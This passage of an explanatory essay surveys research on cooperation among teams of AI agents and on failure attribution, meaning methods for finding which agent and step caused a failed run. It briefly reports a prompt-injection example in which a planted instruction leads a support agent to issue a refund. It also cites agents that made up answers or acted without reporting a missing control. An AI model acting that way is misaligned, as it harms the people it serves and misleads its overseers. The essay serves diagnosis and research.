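o3 gained most from the bonus for helping others, which raised its output from 34 to 100 tasks. Its agents' response rate rose only from 60 to 69 per cent, while the share of ready tasks they submitted rose from 45 to 77 per cent. So the bonus seems to have affected how the agents handled their own work more than how often they responded to others, and its success doesn't show that unwillingness to help was the whole problem.

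Yadav and colleagues say that explicit instructions mainly help models that lack competence, such as GPT-5-mini. But they had earlier classed GPT-5-mini as a model that fails to cooperate, because it performed almost perfectly once answers were automatic. The instructions cover answering as well as asking and submitting, so they can help with either a lack of competence or a lack of cooperation. With them, GPT-5-mini completed 157 tasks and DeepSeek-R1 completed 166, about as many as Gemini 2.5 Pro. These agents may have been willing to cooperate all along but not worked out that cooperating meant answering every request. If so, they didn't fully know their part, and the general instruction to cooperate didn't explain it.

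Hiding information had mixed effects. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4 did worse, perhaps because it had been using the public information to coordinate. However, its results varied so much between runs that the drop may be due to chance. Hiding information also changed several things at once, so we can't tell whether it worked by reducing competition or by giving the agents less to read.

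### Other tests of AI teammates

The percentages for these eight models are weak evidence about newer ones, but several other studies from 2026 examine related failures. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* also separates sharing information from solving the problem. It tests 15 models on 65 problems, first with the information split among team members, so that they must pool it, and then with every member given all of it. If a team succeeds only in the second condition, its members could solve the problem but did not pool the facts. The test doesn't show whether members failed to mention what they knew or failed to use what they heard.

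Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, study what agents learn about their partners by interacting with them. They report that modern models often explore too little, interact in short-sighted and polarised ways, and coordinate worse as a result. Such an agent may not know that help is available, like Cole, the surgeon who never learned that her partner was waiting to be called. If the agent then failed to get help, the partner would wrongly appear to be the one at fault for not giving it.

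When helping means giving something up, players can make a bonus like the one that worked for o3 part of an agreement. *CoopEval* compares four ways of supporting cooperation in games where each player's own interest conflicts with the group's. Between capable models, the two that worked best were contracts, under which players pay each other depending on the outcome, and mediators, which players can let decide for them. Repeating the game worked much less well when partners kept changing.

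Comparing a team with a single agent can help show whether the task needed a team. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026) makes this comparison in 260 configurations, keeping the tasks, tools and computing budgets the same. If one capable agent could have done the work alone, the team's poor result is partly due to somebody's decision to divide the work.

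## Finding the agent responsible when a team of AI agents fails

*Failure attribution* is the task of finding which agent caused a team of AI agents to fail, and at which step, from a written log of what each agent did. Software agents leave such logs, though football players rarely do. Measurements of how ten copies of a model cooperate on average can't identify the agent or step responsible for a particular failure.

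Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual form. Exactly one agent acts at each step. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t of a failed run τ. We replace the mistake with a correct action, leave everything before it unchanged and let the run continue. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, and let τ′ be the corrected run. The pair (i, t) is a *decisive error* if

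Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

This resembles the but-for test, except that everyone's later conduct may change. If several pairs meet the condition, the earliest counts as the cause.

Zhang and colleagues write that the actions after the corrected step are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in any run decisive, even a harmless one, because everything after it would be correct. Later papers mostly assume that the agents continue on their own from the corrected step.

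### How well it works

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of AI agents. A program had assembled most of the teams. The longest logs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team in which an orchestrator instructs agents that browse the web or read files. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels.

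When language models then tried to find the same labels, the best results were 53.5 per cent for agents and 14.2 per cent for steps. Guessing would do about as well on the steps. In Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, random choice finds 19.1 per cent of the steps in the program-built teams' logs and 4.2 per cent in the hand-built team's, which works out at 14 per cent overall.

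By late 2026 the scores were much higher. In October, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reached 72.3 per cent for agents and 52.7 per cent for steps. A month later, *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reached 69.6 and 46.2 per cent with the model Claude Sonnet 5.5. Long logs remain hard. On another benchmark, whose runs average 156 steps, *CoLFA*'s best score for steps was 23.6 per cent.

Scores from different papers are risky to compare. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, February 2026) reported that its method found about 77 per cent of the responsible agents and 45 per cent of the steps, averaged over all the logs. When Luo and colleagues reran the method with two other models, it found 59 to 62 per cent of the agents and 29 to 32 per cent of the steps. A method may also score higher because of where the labelled steps tend to lie in a log, so *Structural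 Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports only how far a method beats a guess based on position.

The labels are also open to doubt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the logs and found 14 of the labels uncertain. In nine of these, the agents had tried several plans in one run, each with its own mistake. In seven, the reviewers saw no clear error at the labelled step. GPT-5's answers matched 53 per cent of the certain labels but only 7 per cent of the uncertain ones.

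In one of the uncertain logs, the orchestrator told the browsing agent to click on a control that did not exist. The browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting that the control was missing. Ma and colleagues think it inappropriate to blame either agent alone.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that a failure often has several valid attributions. Three experts independently judged every step of 289 logs, and they disagreed about the failure step in up to about 60 per cent of cases. For instance, one expert might expect the team to search the web first, while another would accept a team that started by writing code. The paper concludes that models had scored badly largely because the benchmarks accepted only one answer.

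### Running it again

The most direct way to test a step is to change it and run the rest again. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, do this for single agents that solve a problem in many steps. For each step of a failed run:

1. A language model proposes three small corrections.
2. The later steps run again after each correction.
3. The step scores 1 if at least one of the three new runs succeeds, and 0 otherwise.

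The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7 per cent). It did best on school mathematics (52.4 per cent), where one arithmetic error often makes the answer wrong. It did worst on hard questions that required web searches (21.9 per cent), where the agent had often failed to find information that correcting a single step could not supply.

Bonagiri and colleagues carried out these reruns only for the programming tasks, where they ran the corrected programs. For the other three kinds of task, a model predicted how the corrected run would end, so 354 of the 555 repairs rest on predictions.

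Another difficulty is that a failed run may succeed the second time without any correction, because language models choose their words partly at random. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) accounts for this by having the same model make the same decision again, instead of writing in a correction, and then letting the run continue. Repeating this many times gives a failure rate with a confidence interval.

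In Shah's example, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and sends the customer a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund does the damage, but the agent decides to do it one step earlier.

Repeating a step also repeats everything after it. An irrelevant early step, such as looking up the order, will therefore seem to matter, because the agent gets another chance at the real decision. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step whose repetition still clearly lowers the failure rate. After this *point of commitment*, trying again no longer helps.

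Shah tested the method on small artificial models whose causes were known in advance, and leaves out tools with real side effects. For example, an engineer couldn't reasonably issue the same refund a hundred times as a test.

Ma and colleagues divide a team's log wherever the team made a new plan and look for a suspect step in each part. They then rewrite the plan or the orchestrator's instructions at that step and run the whole team again. This rescued 18 per cent of the failed runs in one set of tasks and 28 per cent in another. It confirmed or refuted 30 to 60 per cent of the suspicions and left the rest undecided. If the agents ignore the new instruction, for example, the rerun gives little evidence of whether it would have worked.

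Replay lets us test a software agent's decision in a way we can't test a person's. When the surgeon Bell went golfing, we couldn't tell from her absence whether she would have operated with a willing partner. With a software agent, we can restore the moment of decision, add the willing partner and see what the agent does. The result will be a frequency, such as seven times in ten, and its accuracy depends on how closely we reproduce the original situation. A web page that has since changed may be enough to make it unreliable.

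### Only reading the log

Replaying a run takes time and computing power, so many methods instead have a model read the log and judge what a correction would have done. Wang, Wu and colleagues first turn the log into a graph. A language model divides the run into subtasks and records what each subtask should have achieved, what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and which steps used the results of other steps. It then works backwards from the failure through the subtasks that fell short to the agents and steps within them. An error started at a step that received sound information but produced a wrong result, and mistakes that a later step corrected don't count.

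Under their rule for teams stuck in a loop, the planner is responsible if it keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors. If the planner changes its approach sensibly and the agent carrying out the plan still fails, that agent is responsible.

Liao and colleagues trace the information in the final answer back to its sources and mark where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where somebody corrected it. They search separately for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. This leaves at most four suspect steps, and a model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. The method found 50 per cent of the labelled steps in the program-built teams' logs and 33 per cent in the hand-built team's.

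Liao and colleagues correctly point out that judging a correction instead of making it is consistent with how the experts labelled the logs. But the experts never reran anything either, so a high score means only that a method agrees with careful readers, and both could be wrong about what would have happened.

A newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, avoids this problem. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. Deng and colleagues identified the faulty step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300 of these failed runs, compared with 52.7 per cent on the older benchmark. The drawback is that every failure in the new benchmark has a single correction that works, because removing the inserted error restores the success.

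### Two agents who each left something out

Joint omissions are not always so simple. Suppose a team has to state the combined budget of two departments. Agent 1 has one department's figure and agent 2 has the other's. Agent 1 gets one turn, then agent 2 gets one, and then agent 3 has to write the answer. Neither agent 1 nor agent 2 passes on its figure, so agent 3 guesses and gets it wrong.

This is a double omission. If we correct either agent's turn and leave the other's unchanged, one figure is still missing. A replay can give a different result, because agent 2 acts again after agent 1's correction. If agent 2 sent nothing only because agent 1 sent nothing, it may now send its figure, which would make agent 1's omission decisive. If agent 2 would have sent nothing anyway, the task still fails.

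We could also rescue the run by replacing the third agent's guess with the right total. If we tested only whether some replacement works, we would pick out the one agent that had no way of knowing the answer. Deng and colleagues rule this out by also asking whether a correct alternative was feasible at that step, which is close to our requirement that an agent can omit only what it was able to do.

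Suppose that agents 1 and 2 each have the combined total, so either could have supplied it, just as either Lucy or Linus could have held the ball. Either correction works, and the choice between them is arbitrary. Liao and colleagues grant that several pairs of agent and step may qualify as decisive, and they choose the earliest pair because the benchmark does. That choice is not evidence that the earlier agent was more at fault.

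In failures of this second kind, which Shah discusses, the outcome is bad only if two steps both go wrong. In Shah's test, each step goes wrong with probability 0.3. Repeating one step while holding the other fixed lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.7. The two steps' effects add up to 1.4, but repeating both lowers the rate by only 0.91. Shah therefore uses Shapley shares to split the 0.91 between the steps, and the program estimated these shares at 0.44 and 0.45.

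The same calculation works for the double omission. Repeating either turn while holding the other fixed has no effect, because one figure is still missing. Repeating both gives a 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 chance of success, so each agent's share is about 0.25. The two agents get equal shares in both cases, which is impossible under a method that must name one agent.

Methods that must select a single agent or step as responsible use different tie-breakers. When no single correction would make a run succeed, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction reduces the failure most. It corrects the steps one by one from the start, keeping the earlier corrections and leaving later steps unchanged. After each correction, a model predicts how close the result would come to the right answer. A step's score is the predicted improvement from adding its correction to the earlier ones.

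If we apply these rules to the two budget teams, assuming that only the exact total counts as success and that the agents decide independently, we get:

| Rule | Both figures needed | Either agent has the total |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct one turn, hold the other fixed** | neither agent | both agents |
| **Earliest mistake, with all later turns made correct** | agent 1 | agent 1 |
| **Point of commitment** | agent 1 | agent 2 |
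| **DCFA's score** | agent 2 | agent 1 |

For the last row, when both figures are needed, correcting only agent 1's turn doesn't help, but correcting agent 2's turn as well fully fixes the failure. When either agent has the total, correcting agent 1's turn is enough. So for both teams, the point of commitment and DCFA's score give opposite answers, although the agents behaved identically.

It would be better to choose between the two agents by what each was supposed to do. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), another benchmark paper, uses a rule of this kind. It places the decisive step where the failure becomes inevitable. If one agent invents a fact and a later agent with the explicit job of checking facts misses it, the checker is responsible for the failure. By that rule, agent 2 is responsible for the missing total if its job was to supply whatever agent 1 left out. But the rule seems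 to put too little blame on the agent that invented the fact.

It would be more natural to let the answer include more than one agent. The benchmark in *POIROT* (2026) does this for two teams, one in clinical rehabilitation and one in financial trading. A method has to classify each agent as at fault or not, and it scores only if every classification is right. We could then name both agents who withheld their figures. Other researchers avoid the problem. For example, the training data in *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) contain only runs with a single error.

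### An agent that stays silent

So far, each agent had a turn and left something out, so there was a step to correct. Suppose instead that agent 2 never gets a turn. A decisive error pairs an agent with a step at which it acted, so agent 2 can't be held responsible, whatever it knew. If it had no way of speaking up, that seems right, because it was unable to help. The orchestrator made the omission by never calling on it.

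In many teams, though, agents can send a message at any time. An agent that sends no message has omitted something, but the log may contain no entry for the omission. Ma and colleagues leave out runs in which agents act at their own pace, and the formal definition of the task assumes that agents take turns.

Several methods do look for missing actions. Liao and colleagues check whether agents carried out required actions, and Deng and colleagues list steps that left out a necessary operation. *EDGE* (Hou, Pitre and colleagues, 2026) repairs an error by rewriting the input or output of the step where it occurred. These methods can handle an agent that spoke but left out the important part, but not one that never spoke.

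Methods that trace the flow of information may even miss an agent that withholds it. To reduce computation, Luo and colleagues start from the final result and collect earlier steps linked to it by a handover between agents or a recurring detail, such as a number. The model must choose the culprit from these steps. If an agent withholds a figure, that figure does not recur anywhere, so the agent may never be considered. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their candidate steps depend on whether the recorded links connect the relevant steps.

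Even when a log records an omission, it can look minor next to another agent's response to it. In one of the Who&When logs, a team had to find the missing character in a short computer program. The browsing agent returned an incomplete list of the language's commands, the orchestrator passed it on unchecked, and a third agent made up an answer. DCFA identifies the third agent as responsible, which matches the label. The rationale is that missing information is often recoverable, since a later agent can look it up, whereas an invented answer is hard to detect. That is sensible advice for a programmer, but it means that an agent that leaves a gap will often escape notice if a partner fills it badly.

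An engineer could test whether a missing message contributed to the failure by adding it. Shah's method allows changes to the history that an agent sees before it decides. The engineer could insert agent 2's figure there, rerun the team many times, and compare the success rate with that of runs containing an irrelevant extra message. If the figure raises the success rate and the irrelevant message does not, the figure's absence mattered. The experiment still would not show which agent should have sent it. That depends on each agent's role, which may be in the instructions the engineer gave them.

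### What engineers can do with the answer

To repair a single run, an engineer needs only one correction that works. If two would work, it doesn't matter which one is labelled, and the engineer can make the easier one. Bonagiri and colleagues choose the correction that changes the fewest words. A label that leads to a repair may be more useful than one that matches the experts' label, but Luo and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether their attributions lead to repairs.

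Diagnoses can also help agents with later tasks. Deng and colleagues gave their diagnoses to a program that writes reusable instructions for agents. The agents' accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than when the program didn't have the diagnoses.

Reassigning tasks requires more evidence, because an agent that failed once may have been unlucky. If the earliest decisive error always counts as the cause, a tally of blame over a hundred runs will be biased against agents that act early, such as an orchestrator that opens every run. An engineer who wants to replace the weakest member should therefore record every correction that would have worked. Another safeguard, from In and colleagues, is to rank the steps by how many experts faulted them and start with those that every expert faulted. DCFA's developers warn against using it to judge accountability automatically, since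 its explanations may be wrong.

Sometimes the fault lies in how the agents are supposed to work together. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field, observe that existing teams largely lack ways to use a diagnosis to change their structure, roles or rules for collaboration, so a human engineer usually has to make those changes. For the budget team, the engineer could tell the third agent to ask for any missing figure before it answers, and give the other agents another turn to reply. If they do reply, the team will succeed even if no one has settled whether agent 1 or agent 2 was to blame last time.
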